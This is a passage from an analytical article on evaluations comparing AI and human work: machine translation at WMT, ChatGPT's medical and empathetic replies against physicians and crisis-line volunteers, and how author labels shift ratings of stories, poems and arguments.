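| First, with no machine | English to Icelandic and Japanese |
| First | English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian and Korean; Japanese to Chinese |
| Second | English to Chinese and Ukrainian; Czech to German and Ukrainian |
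| Third | English to Czech and Russian |
| Fourth | English to Serbian |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system in 14 language pairs, so it must have beaten the human translation in most of the nine pairs where the human translation fell outside the top group. In Icelandic, it trailed the human translation by 20 points.

These results are much better evidence for the machines than Microsoft's were. In English to Czech, according to the 2020 paper by Läubli and colleagues, a machine beat the human translation at WMT in 2018, then lost to it in 2019 after the organisers removed source texts that were themselves translations and gave raters more context. By 2025, machines were ahead again under the stricter method. WMT did not test Chinese to English that year, so its results do not settle Microsoft's original claim.

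The human baseline remains the weak point because different agencies translated into different languages, and some probably did better work than others. The Russian translation, which came third, also had the lowest average score from two AI models that checked the human versions. Since it was one agency's work on one set of texts, a machine that beat it has not been shown to beat Russian translators in general.

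Literary texts were the easiest for machines, but this is weak evidence about novels. The English literary sample was two chapters of one amateur story from the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own. The Japanese sample came from two short stories by Yamamoto Shūgorō, published in 1938 and 1942. Marking errors is also a poor way to judge whether a translated novel keeps its author's voice.

In 2026, WMT changed its method again. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists a findings paper on "contrastive" human evaluation, and *Contrastive ESA* (2026) is about rating several translations at once. Seeing alternatives can help a rater notice an omission, but it may also make a translation's score depend on the others shown with it.

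People still have an advantage in translating specialist texts. In a 2026 competition on Turkish translations of English scientific texts, a small fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at correcting complete translations with the help of a glossary. But FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports that models were well behind human experts at following the terminology specialists use.

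## Separating the text from its label in medical and emotional advice

Unlike translation raters, people reading medical advice or words of comfort usually have nothing to check the text against, so their opinions may depend more on who they think wrote it.

### ChatGPT against volunteer doctors

On the Reddit forum r/AskDocs, doctors whose credentials the moderators have checked answer strangers' medical questions. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, randomly drew 195 questions that a physician had answered there in October 2022. That December they put the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. For each question, three health professionals from the research team judged the answers blind, picking the better one and scoring both from 1 to 5.

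| | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 585 evaluations that preferred it | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Quality of information | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Empathy | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Average length | 211 words | 52 words |

The evaluators did not always prefer the answer that scored higher for information quality. One person had run into a metal bar and asked whether to see a doctor about the lump on their head. The physician replied with a short list of warning signs, which scored higher for information than ChatGPT's answer (4.67 against 4.33). All three evaluators still preferred ChatGPT's answer, which scored 4.67 for empathy against the physician's 2.33.

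Length may explain part of ChatGPT's lead. When Ayers and colleagues kept only the longest quarter of the physicians' answers, the share preferring ChatGPT fell from 79% to 62%. The lengths still weren't equal. A physician's answer needed only about 62 words to be in that quarter, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's answers had at least 168. Physicians who wrote more may also have thought harder about the question, so the drop may not be due to length alone.

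UC San Diego's announcement, *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*, refers to physicians in general, but the physicians in the study were volunteers writing to strangers whom they could not examine and would probably never hear from again. Their answers are a fair baseline for someone choosing between the forum and a chatbot, but a poor one for how doctors write to their own patients, whose histories they know and whose care they are responsible for.

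The same model lost almost every comparison with doctors who answered questions as part of their job. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, used 70 questions that clinicians had sent to the drug information service of Hannover Medical School in Germany. The service's staff typically took about 30 to 120 minutes per answer, and a senior physician approved each one. Three doctors compared these answers with GPT-3.5's and preferred the staff's in 97% to 100% of cases, although these were shorter (a median of 77 words against 186). They found factual errors in 33% to 56% of ChatGPT's answers, including one that described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and in 6% to 17% of the staff's.

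This reversal probably has other causes besides the better human baseline. The questions were also harder and in German, and the three doctors recognized ChatGPT's answers almost every time, so prejudice against AI could have influenced them.

Newer models still get better ratings than physicians on the forum's questions. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors judged answers to health questions from Reddit on ten criteria. Physicians' replies received significantly more negative ratings than replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on every criterion except the use of references.

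### Crossing the real source with the stated one

Ayers and colleagues hid the source of each answer, so they could not show how people react when they learn that a chatbot wrote it. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) tested this with a crossed-label design in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*. They took 65 of the 195 questions at random and analysed ratings from 1,454 lay raters in the United States. Each rater read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient and rated the answer from 1 to 5. The researchers told some raters that a physician had written the answer and others that a chatbot had, which was false for about half of the raters.

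| Average empathy rating | Physician label | Chatbot label |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answer | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician's answer | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the physicians' answers under the physician label (3.65 − 2.58) and 0.97 points higher under the chatbot label (3.30 − 2.33). The content effect is the average of the two, 1.02 points. Compared with the chatbot label, the physician label raised scores by 0.35 points for ChatGPT's answers and 0.25 for the physicians' answers, so the label effect averages 0.30 points.

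With true labels, the label effect reduces the AI's lead. With swapped labels, it increases the lead:

- True labels: 1.02 − 0.30 = 0.72, which is also 3.30 − 2.58.
- Swapped labels: 1.02 + 0.30 = 1.32, which is also 3.65 − 2.33.

The AI's lead is therefore almost twice as large with swapped labels (1.32) as with true ones, although the texts are the same. The swapped-label figure has little practical use, because few physicians pass their own writing off as a chatbot's. If a clinic sends chatbot text under a doctor's name, the relevant lead is the 1.07 in the physician-label column. The lead falls to 0.72 if the clinic discloses the chatbot.

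The label affected ratings of trust more than ratings of information quality. For trust, the label effect was 0.36 and the content effect was 0.82. For information quality, they were about 0.19 and 0.91. This makes sense if people judge information mainly by reading it but also consider who is responsible for it when deciding whether to trust it.

Ruben and colleagues had no raters who saw unlabelled answers, so their data cannot show whether the physician label raised ratings, the chatbot label lowered them, or both. The data also cannot show how large the lead would be in a blind test. The lead would be about 1.02 if unlabelled answers got ratings halfway between the two columns, but raters who correctly guessed the source might rate answers more like those who saw true labels.

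### Why the label groups were so unequal

Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and excluded 1,030 of them, or 41%. To stay in the sample, participants had to pass an attention check, summarize the patient's question accurately and correctly recall whether the researchers had named a physician or a chatbot as the author. Of those who remained, 978 had seen the physician label and only 476 the chatbot label. The groups that read ChatGPT's and the physicians' answers were almost the same size (721 and 733).

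The researchers report that they assigned people to the four conditions at random, but don't explain why the numbers were unequal. They may have deliberately assigned twice as many people to the physician label. If they assigned equal numbers, they must have kept about 79% of those who saw the physician label and only 38% of those who saw the chatbot label.

The recall question could have caused such a difference. The instructions told everyone that the patient's question came from a forum called AskDocs, which suggests that a doctor answered it. Someone who skimmed the page would tend to answer "physician". That answer was correct in one label group but was grounds for exclusion in the other.

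Excluding more people from some groups than from others can bias the four averages, although unequal group sizes alone do not. People who remembered that a chatbot was the stated author may have been more attentive, or had stronger opinions about AI, than those who forgot. The label effect of 0.30 would then partly reflect differences between the people in the two label groups. It would also describe only readers who notice the label, and the effect on all readers could be smaller. The content effect is less likely to be biased in this way because the researchers kept nearly equal numbers of people for each kind of text.

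Two other figures are reasons for caution. Among people who saw the chatbot label, 13% of those who read a physician's answer described themselves as gender diverse, compared with 1% of those who read ChatGPT's. Random assignment would almost never produce such a large difference, so something else affected the groups or the data contain an error. In a direct comparison of the two kinds of text, the paper also reports average empathy ratings of 3.25 for ChatGPT and 2.60 for the physicians, a lead of only 0.65. No weighting of the four averages in the table can produce these numbers, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

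*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* also found a label effect. Its 1,050 participants read medical advice that the researchers attributed to a human, an AI or both. They rated the "human" advice as more empathic (a standardised effect size of 0.27) and more reliable (0.28) than the "AI" advice, but no easier to understand. They rated the "human + AI" advice no higher than the "AI" advice.

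### Compassion from laypeople and crisis-line volunteers

Emotional support needs less factual knowledge than medical advice, and researchers can choose human writers who are skilled at it. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 people. Participants read short first-person descriptions of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. They rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5 and chose the better reply.

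In the first two experiments, ten laypeople wrote replies, and the researchers used those from the five whom a panel judged most compassionate. In the other two, five volunteers at a Toronto crisis helpline wrote the human replies. The researchers used all of GPT-4's replies, so in the first two experiments only the human side benefited from selection.

| Human writers | Source shown? | AI's lead in compassion | AI's share of choices |
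|---|---|---|---|
| Selected laypeople (experiment 1) | No | 0.58 | Not stated |
| Selected laypeople (experiment 2) | No | 0.65 | 68% |
| Selected laypeople (experiment 2) | Yes | 0.27 | 57% |
| Crisis-line volunteers (experiment 3) | No | 0.83 | 74% |
| Crisis-line volunteers (experiment 3) | Yes | 0.38 | 62% |
| Crisis-line volunteers (experiment 4) | Yes | 0.50 | Not stated |

True labels cut the AI's lead by more than half in experiments 2 and 3 but did not reverse it. In the study by Ruben and colleagues, the label effect was only about 30% of the content effect. Participants in experiments 2 and 3 saw both labels side by side, which may have made the difference in source harder to ignore.

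The "expert humans" of the title are a narrow comparison group. The five volunteers had trained to help people by telephone, where they can ask questions and adjust their tone, but in the experiment they each wrote a single reply to a stranger's description. In a supplementary comparison, their replies were no more compassionate than those of the selected laypeople, so the training apparently gave them no advantage in this format. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 can write a more compassionate-sounding short message than these people did, but weak evidence about a conversation with a crisis worker.

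The raters were also outsiders judging replies to someone else. Ovsyannikova and colleagues acknowledge that recipients might react differently.

### Feeling heard

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked participants to describe a complicated situation in their own lives. Each participant then received a reply from a person or an AI, under a label that might be true or false. AI replies made participants feel more heard than human replies did, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But participants felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

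According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues, participants who saw true labels felt equally heard by people and AI. By the arithmetic above, the content effect and the label effect were about the same size and cancelled out. If the researchers had used only true labels, they would have found no difference and missed both effects.

People may value a reply less if they merely suspect that AI helped write it. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues attributed the same AI-written messages to either a human or an AI. The research included nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, according to Hebrew University. Participants rated the messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. Those who suspected that AI had helped with a "human" message found it less empathic.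 The researchers did not assign these suspicions at random, so participants may have become suspicious because a message disappointed them.

### Choosing a human and rating the AI higher

In all these rating experiments, the researchers decided who would answer, but Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In three of their four studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to learn that their father had just died. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it. They repeated this process for a total of 16 or 20 rounds. In the last study, participants described six situations from their own lives, chose a source for each and later received up to two replies.

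| Who wrote the human replies | Human chosen | AI's lead in ratings | AI's lead in perceived effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student research assistants (study 1) | 57% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Student research assistants (study 2) | 58% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Selected laypeople and crisis-line volunteers (study 3) | 62% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Online participants, replying to real situations (study 4) | 58% | 0.26 | 0.23 |

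The ratings are for empathy on a seven-point scale, except in study 1, which combined six questions. Effort is on a five-point scale.

The preference for humans was consistent but modest. In the first study, participants chose humans between 11 and 12 times out of 20 on average, and a quarter of them chose AI most of the time. Some people may have switched between the decks out of curiosity.

The AI's lead in ratings depended on who wrote the human replies. It was 0.83 against the research assistants in study 2 and only 0.18 in study 3, which used human replies from the experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues. The situations and the AI replies also differed between the studies, so the human writers may not account for all of the difference.

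Letting people choose also makes the ratings harder to interpret, because participants rated AI replies only in situations for which they had chosen AI. If they took certain kinds of problem to the AI, or chose it when they were in the mood for it, its ratings would be higher than under random assignment. In study 3, 13 of the 195 participants never chose AI, so the people most opposed to it contributed no ratings of its replies. AI replies also received higher ratings in the experiments with random assignment, so this selection is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

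### Why ratings, choices and benefits differ

The result that Wenger and colleagues call a paradox compares ratings with choices, which measure different things. People rate a message after reading it, but they choose a deck before seeing the message, and that choice may express a wish for contact with another person, whatever that person writes. Someone can prefer a friend's clumsy condolence card to a beautifully written one from a company without misjudging either text.

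Some of the data support this explanation. The AI did not consistently beat the better human replies on how connected participants felt to the responder or how authentic the reply seemed, the qualities that someone who wants human contact would care about most. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, reports that people prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it. But a general dislike of AI could produce the same choices, and Wenger and colleagues accept that it may be part of the reason.

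A third question is whether the replies help the people who receive them. Wenger and colleagues conclude that people benefit from AI empathy, but their evidence is that participants said a reply made them feel comforted, cared for or validated just after reading it. They did not test whether anyone felt better the next day. In medicine, relying on ratings can be dangerous, because a patient may follow an answer that is kind but wrong. Ruben and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct.

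### Length and visible effort

A long reply can seem caring because it looks as if someone took trouble over it. In the study by Ruben and colleagues, research assistants who did not know the sources scored each answer from 1 to 3 on 13 features. The largest difference was in how hurried the answers seemed, with physicians scoring 2.42 and ChatGPT 1.11. ChatGPT's answers also contained more reassurance, more acknowledgement of the patient's feelings and more references to what the patient had written. These features take up space, so cutting ChatGPT's answers to 52 words would also remove some of the empathy.

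Participants in the studies by Wenger and colleagues thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than people had, although a chatbot produces a paragraph in seconds. The more effort they saw in a reply, the more empathetic they found it. In studies 2 and 3, this link was stronger for human replies than for AI ones. Perhaps people value effort more when it requires a sacrifice from the writer. But the researchers did not vary effort experimentally, so participants may simply have assumed that the replies they liked took more work.

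If visible effort matters to raters, the time researchers give the human writers can determine the result. In *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), 30 people rated replies from ChatGPT and Claude at 4.1 out of 5 for compassion and health professionals' replies at 2.6. Longer replies typically scored higher. The professionals received modest pay and took 8 to 15 minutes to answer nine prompts, or roughly 50 to 100 seconds each.

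Length alone does not make evaluators prefer an answer. In the Hannover study, the three doctors who judged the answers almost always preferred the staff's shorter ones, in which they found far fewer factual errors.

### When an AI label helps

People sometimes prefer to confide in a machine because they do not expect it to think badly of them. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, asked 600 employed Americans to imagine arriving late for work and then played them a recording of a rude supervisor. Participants wrote about how this made them feel. They all heard the same supportive recording in reply, but half believed it came from a coworker and half from an AI.

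| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | AI label | Coworker label |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the supporter's judgment | 3.00 | 3.45 |
| Anxiety | 3.19 | 3.73 |
| Stress | 2.97 | 3.39 |

Here the label effect favours AI. A second experiment with 1,099 people gave similar results and added a group who believed the message came from a stranger at a support hotline. The AI label also did better than the stranger label, so fear of what a colleague might think does not fully explain the effect.

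The benefit was less clear in real exchanges. Another 448 people each described a bad encounter they had had and received one reply from either GPT-3.5 or another participant. Those who wrote to the AI were less afraid of judgment (1.39 versus 1.74), but the two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, stress or negative mood. Fear was already low in both groups, which left little room for improvement. The replies also differed in quality, which may have hidden a small benefit of the label.

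An AI label can also raise ratings when people expect little from AI. In two further experiments, everyone chatted with the same GPT-4o chatbot, but some believed they were talking to a trained hotline worker. Participants rated the supporter from 0 (less empathetic than expected) to 100 (more empathetic than expected). The chatbot averaged 72 when labeled as AI and 65 when labeled as human in one experiment, and 59 and 50 in the other.

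This does not contradict the finding that people rate the same words as less empathic under an AI label, because here the ratings are compared with what people expected. Before chatting, participants in the first of these experiments rated AI's capacity for empathy at 2.8 out of 7 and humans' at 6.2. Suppose someone with these expectations then rates the chatbot's empathy at 4 under an AI label and 6 under a human label. The AI label has lowered the rating by 2 points, but the 4 is still 1.2 points above what the person expected from an AI, while the 6 is 0.2 points below what they expected from a human.

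Participants in the second of these experiments also rated the support more effective when they thought it came from AI (3.00 against 2.59). Low expectations may again be the reason, but some people in the other group may have suspected that their "hotline worker" was a chatbot and resented the deception. If low expectations are the cause, this advantage should shrink as people get used to chatbots that write sympathetic replies. The advantage from reduced fear of judgment may also change, since Raveendhran and Foulk collected the data for their two experiments with the rude supervisor in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

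## What source labels do to ratings of stories, poems and arguments

An AI label can make a message of support more welcome, but it usually lowers the ratings of a story or poem. Researchers have measured this drop many times, but it is less certain what causes it and whether the readers who give lower ratings are making a mistake.

### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, reports the largest series of tests. The series had 16 experiments and 27,491 participants, according to *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026). Each participant read a short text and rated it, either for quality, creativity and enjoyment or for general appeal. Some participants believed that an AI had written the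 text, while others read the same text believing that a person had written it.

Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports that the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%. A text that averages 5 out of 7 under a human label would lose about 0.3 points. That could reverse the result of a close contest between human and AI writing, but not a lopsided one.

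The human label carried little prestige. It credited the text to "a poet" in the first experiment and only to a participant in an earlier study in the other 15.

Raj, Berg and Seamans tried repeatedly to make the effect disappear.

| What they changed | What happened to the AI label's effect |
|---|---|
| First or third person, poetry or prose, emotional tone | No consistent change |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for alien characters in one experiment, but not in the next |
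| Whether readers judged artistry or objective quality and coherence | No significant change |
| An article about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities, read beforehand | No significant change |
| A human name and gender for the AI | Larger in one experiment out of five |
| A person and an AI presented as collaborators | About as large as for AI alone |

The exceptions in the table carry little weight, because a few of so many comparisons would be statistically significant by chance.

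ChatGPT wrote the texts in the first 15 experiments. The last one used five winning stories from the Writer's Digest short story competitions from 2018 to 2022, which people had presumably written without AI. Readers who believed that an AI had written one of these stories rated its appeal 0.39 points lower than readers who credited a person alone. The drop was the same for readers who believed that a person had used AI to write it.

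These experiments cannot show whether AI writes better or worse than people, as Raj himself told Dolan, because each comparison used the same text under different labels. Each experiment also used only three to eight texts. All the data come from March 2023 to June 2024, when chatbots were still new to many readers.

### Perceived authenticity

Raj, Berg and Seamans think readers mark down AI writing because they find it less authentic. They tested this with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable. Suppose the AI label lowers authenticity ratings by 1 point and, among readers who saw the same label, each additional point of authenticity goes with 0.3 more points of appeal. The label would then lower appeal by an estimated 0.3 points (1 × 0.3) through authenticity. If the label lowers appeal by 0.3 points in total, authenticity accounts for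 the whole effect.

The results nearly fit this pattern. Eight of the experiments measured authenticity, and adjusting for it made the label's effect statistically insignificant in nearly every case.

This is weaker evidence for the explanation than it may seem, because the researchers could randomly assign labels but not feelings of authenticity. Each reader gave both ratings within a few minutes, so someone who disliked a story may have rated it less authentic for that reason. Some readers may also take "authentic" to mean "written by a person", in which case the analysis partly explains the label's effect by the label itself. In some experiments, other measures, including how much effort the writing seemed to have taken, accounted for the effect equally well.

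### Why an earlier study found no effect for stories

The same team, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), had first reported different results in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, a preprint they have since withdrawn. In that version, an AI label lowered the ratings of poems but made no meaningful difference to those of stories.

In the story experiment, 1,383 people each read a ChatGPT text of 500 to 600 words about the moon landing, the *Mona Lisa* or the disappearance of the pilot Amelia Earhart. Half the texts were fiction and half non-fiction. In the poem experiment, 1,342 people each read a poem about regret, memory or impermanence. The AI label lowered the poems' ratings by 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations, mainly for poems in the first person. Raj and colleagues suggested that readers object to AI when the writing conveys a distinctly human experience.

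Their later experiments did not support this explanation. The label also lowered the ratings of prose, and first-person writing did not consistently suffer more.

Chance may explain part of the change. With 1,383 people in two groups, the standard error of the label effect is about 0.05 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.15, an experiment of this size would still miss it about one time in five. The non-fiction texts may also have mattered, since readers may care less about who wrote a factual account of the moon landing. ChatGPT was also only a few months old at the time, and its novelty may have offset some of the dislike.

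The poem experiment became the first of the 16. The team left out of the later average a pilot experiment with non-fiction texts, evidently the one with the moon landing, but including it would have changed the average little. Still, someone who had read only the 2023 preprint could reasonably have concluded that labels do not matter for stories.

### The Villanova study and its press coverage

The Villanova study, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in August 2026, measured the effect of a story's content as well as the effect of its label. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026) names Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg as the study's authors. According to their preprint, *Bot or not*, half of the participants saw a human label on their story and half a ChatGPT label.

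Readers rated ChatGPT's stories higher than human-written ones for quality and for how absorbing they were. They also rated stories higher on both measures when the label said a human wrote them. ChatGPT's stories labeled as human-written got the highest ratings, according to The Star, as one would expect if the two effects add up.

The published article reports 1,682 participants in the rating experiment, while the preprint reports 1,498. Both versions seem to have the same 905 people in the two experiments on guessing the source. Reason Why's *La paradoja de la escritura con IA* gives a total of more than 2,500, which fits the article's figures (1,682 + 905 = 2,587) but not the preprint's (1,498 + 905 = 2,403). The 184 additional people could come from further recruitment or less strict exclusions. The direction of the results is the same in both versions.

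Some press coverage described the experiment incorrectly. Il Foglio reported that each participant read six stories, but each read only one. According to the summary of Mehrotra's *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (2026), the AI stories often got better ratings, but only until readers learned who had really written them.

Each reader in the rating experiment saw one label, in many cases a false one, and gave one set of ratings. The label effect is therefore a difference between groups that saw different labels, and it doesn't show whether people change their minds after learning who the true author is. To test that, researchers would have to collect ratings, reveal the author and ask again. The second ratings would also reflect people's concern for how they look, because some would stick to their first rating to seem consistent and others would lower it out of embarrassment.

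Every reader saw a label, and ChatGPT's stories led overall, so Mehrotra's summary is also wrong to imply that the lead vanished once readers saw one. With only true labels, ChatGPT's stories would still lead if the content effect is larger than the label effect, as in the experiments on medical advice.

The content effect is the less certain of the two because it rests on three ChatGPT stories and three human ones. If ChatGPT and the human authors were equally good, ChatGPT would still have the better story in all three matched pairs one time in eight. University of Florida's earlier *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports the opposite content effect, with people's stories more engaging than ChatGPT's, although an AI label lowered ratings whoever had written the story. AI may have improved between the two studies, but the studies also used different human stories.

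### Swapped labels on summaries and persuasive texts

Source labels affect ratings of news summaries as well as poems. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries of news articles, rephrased texts and persuasive writing. Raters could not tell human texts from AI texts in a blind test, but they strongly favoured texts labelled "Human Generated". They did so even when the researchers had swapped the labels and the text marked as human was the AI's, so they were responding to the labels rather than the wording.

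Zhu and colleagues describe the preference for the human label as "a preference score of over 30%". This score measures the influence of the label, not a difference in quality between human and AI texts. If it is the gap between the two labels' shares of the choices, the human label won by at least 65% to 35%. If it means that the human label received over 30% more choices than the other label, the result was at least 57% to 43%. It cannot be the share of raters who chose the human label, because most would then have preferred the other one.

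Choosing between two texts can magnify small differences. When the texts seem equally good, a slight preference for human authors may decide the choice, although it would hardly change a score on a seven-point scale. So the results also don't show that this label effect is five times as large as the 6.2% in the creative writing experiments.

### Do labels punish AI or reward humans?

Raj, Berg and Seamans call the difference in ratings a penalty for AI, but it could equally be a bonus for the human label. As with the medical answers, researchers can tell the two apart only by including a group that sees no label.

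*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) included a control group that was not told who had written the text. In January 2026, 505 Americans each read 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as a sweeping conclusion from a few cases. The other four groups were each told a different source for the comments: a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. People had actually written all the comments with AI assistance.

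Participants rated the logic of each comment from 1 to 5. At the end they rated the commenter on eight adjectives, such as "competent" and "friendly".

| Average rating | Human label | AI label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter, all participants | 3.91 | 3.15 | 3.11 |
| Commenter, participants who recalled their label correctly | 3.90 | 3.14 | 3.02 |
| Logic of comments with a fallacy | 3.35 | 2.53 | 2.40 |
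| Logic of comments without a fallacy | 3.77 | 3.81 | 3.87 |

The AI label made no significant difference compared with no label, while the human label raised the ratings of the commenter and of the faulty arguments. This suggests that a human label raises ratings more than an AI label lowers them. Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline reached the same conclusion about persuasive content in their 2023 article, *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*.

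The control group is not a perfectly neutral point of comparison, however. Its members may have assumed that the comments came from AI. If a share q of them did, and they rated the commenter just as the AI-label group did, the control group's average would be:

(1 − q) × 3.91 + q × 3.15

q would have to be slightly above 100% to produce 3.11. Sampling error could explain the excess, but nearly everyone in the group would still have had to assume that an AI wrote the comments. It seems more likely that the statement "All comments are written by a human" does more than confirm what readers already believe, perhaps by acting as a guarantee.

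Alternatively, readers may distrust a comment with no stated source. When Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rank the five options, 461 of the 505 put "no source disclosure" last. Participants also rated the commenter just after answering a question about which source the study had named, so the control group may have noticed the omission. The question cannot explain the ratings of logic, which came before it and show the same pattern.

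Ratings of the commenter differ by about 0.9 standard deviations between the human and AI labels, a surprisingly large gap that is several times what other researchers have found for stories and poems. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

Labels disclosing help from AI lowered ratings less here than in the fiction experiments. The commenter averaged 3.63 under the label "human with AI assistance" and 3.23 under "AI with human assistance". Participants tended to picture the first as a person's ideas with some polish from AI, and the second as AI's ideas with corrections from a person. Readers of an argument may mostly want the idea to come from a person. In a story, the wording is a large part of the work, which could be why Raj, Berg and Seamans found that the label "a person using AI" brought no better ratings than AI alone.

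Whether an AI label lowers ratings or a human label raises them matters for disclosure laws, which the US Congress is considering, according to Michigan Ross. If work labeled as AI is rated no worse than unlabeled work, a duty to disclose AI would do little harm to those who use it, and a "human-made" mark would be valuable to writers. If the AI label lowers ratings, disclosure would hurt those who use AI, and some publishers would be tempted to hide their use of it. The experiment with news comments supports the first view, but the result may not hold for novels.

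### What readers pay

A reader can give an AI story a lower rating without giving anything up. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether the label also affects what people do. They had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the American author Jason Brown, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. All 654 participants read a short biography of Brown. Half then learned that ChatGPT had written the story, and the other half went on believing that Brown had.

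The researchers interrupted the story and let participants give up part of a 50-cent bonus or do up to six minutes of typing to read the ending. Participants stated the most money they would give up and the most typing they would do, and a computer then drew an amount at random. Anyone whose maximum was at least as high as the drawn amount gave that amount, not their maximum, and read on. Participants had a reason to answer honestly, because stating too little could make them miss an ending that was worth the drawn amount to them, and stating too much could make them give more than the ending was worth.

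| Outcome | Difference between the two labels |
|---|---|
| Rating of the story | 0.28 standard deviations lower under the AI label |
| Money offered for the ending | 0.2 cents, or 1.1% (not significant) |
| Work offered for the ending | 0.04 minutes, or 1.7% (not significant) |
| Time spent reading | About 2% less under the AI label (not significant) |

Abel and Johnson conclude that a professed bias against AI may be a poor guide to what people will pay. But their experiment could easily have missed a drop in payment that matched the drop in ratings. Among their participants, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in the ratings should reduce the average offer by only about 1.3 cents (0.28 × 4.8). The reported difference and its p-value of 0.86 imply a margin of error of about 2 cents either way.

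The result still makes a large effect on payment unlikely, at least for people who have already begun a story. They may want to know how it ends whoever wrote it. The experiment did not test whether people would start a story with an AI label, and a private choice about a few cents may not resemble buying a book. The label may also have affected how people read, since participants in the AI group were 6.6 percentage points less likely to remember who had said a certain line.

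One of the 16 experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans included a similar test. Its 864 participants could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another text, and the label made no significant difference to how many did. This result adds little evidence, because the label also did not clearly lower the ratings in that experiment, except when the AI had a human name and personality.

People sometimes favour AI less in their choices than in their ratings. In Wenger and colleagues' empathy studies, participants rated the AI's replies higher but more often chose to hear from a human.

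### Bias or a legitimate interest in the author

If a reader rates a story 5 out of 7 when it is labeled as human work and 4 when it is labeled as AI work, the reader is responding to something other than the words. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the rating is supposed to measure.

The label effect is most clearly a bias when people rate arguments, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on who wrote it. In the experiment with news comments, people who saw the human label rated faulty reasoning 0.82 points higher than people who saw the AI label did. They also finished sooner than most of the other groups, so they may have checked the arguments less carefully.

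Some judgments of fiction are open to this criticism too. Abel and Johnson's participants called the same story more predictable when they believed ChatGPT had written it.

Readers may have a legitimate interest in who wrote a text, because people value many things partly for how they were made. Abel and Johnson compare human writing to handmade goods, which can cost more than machine-made ones that work equally well. Someone can pay extra for a handmade bowl without misjudging how well it works. In their experiment, 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Of these, 81% said it was more meaningful and 64% said they cared about writers' livelihoods. Both reasons concern the author, and someone could hold them while accepting that the human and AI texts are identical.

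Knowing who wrote a text can also be part of understanding it. A first-person poem about regret suggests that its writer feels regret, and a reader may feel cheated to learn that no one felt it. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* cites research in which people found the same metaphors more meaningful, and interpreted them more richly, when they believed the writer was a famous poet rather than a computer program. On this view, hiding the label withholds relevant information that readers are entitled to use.

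People who said they valued human writing more did not offer significantly more money for it. This doesn't show that they were insincere, because the sums were tiny and people often don't pay for things they value.

A better objection comes from the experiment in which Raj, Berg and Seamans asked some readers to judge a text's artistry and others to judge its objective quality and coherence. Readers who care about the author have a reason to value a story less when it is labelled as AI-written, but not to find it less coherent. If that fully explained the label effect, the label should have mattered less to readers who were judging coherence. Among 3,590 participants, the label's effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. Readers may have ignored the instructions and reported how much they liked the text, since the rating scale measured its appeal. Even so, the result suggests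 that at least part of the label effect is a bias.

The effect of source labels matters most to people who write without AI. Readers gave the prize-winning stories lower ratings when they wrongly believed that an AI had written them, so a false suspicion can lower a human author's ratings just as a true label lowers a chatbot's. Readers with a legitimate interest in human work have no reason to want that outcome.

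## When raters in a blind test guess the source

Even in a blind test, raters may guess from the text whether a person or an AI wrote it, and that guess can change their ratings much as a label does.

### How guesses change the win rate

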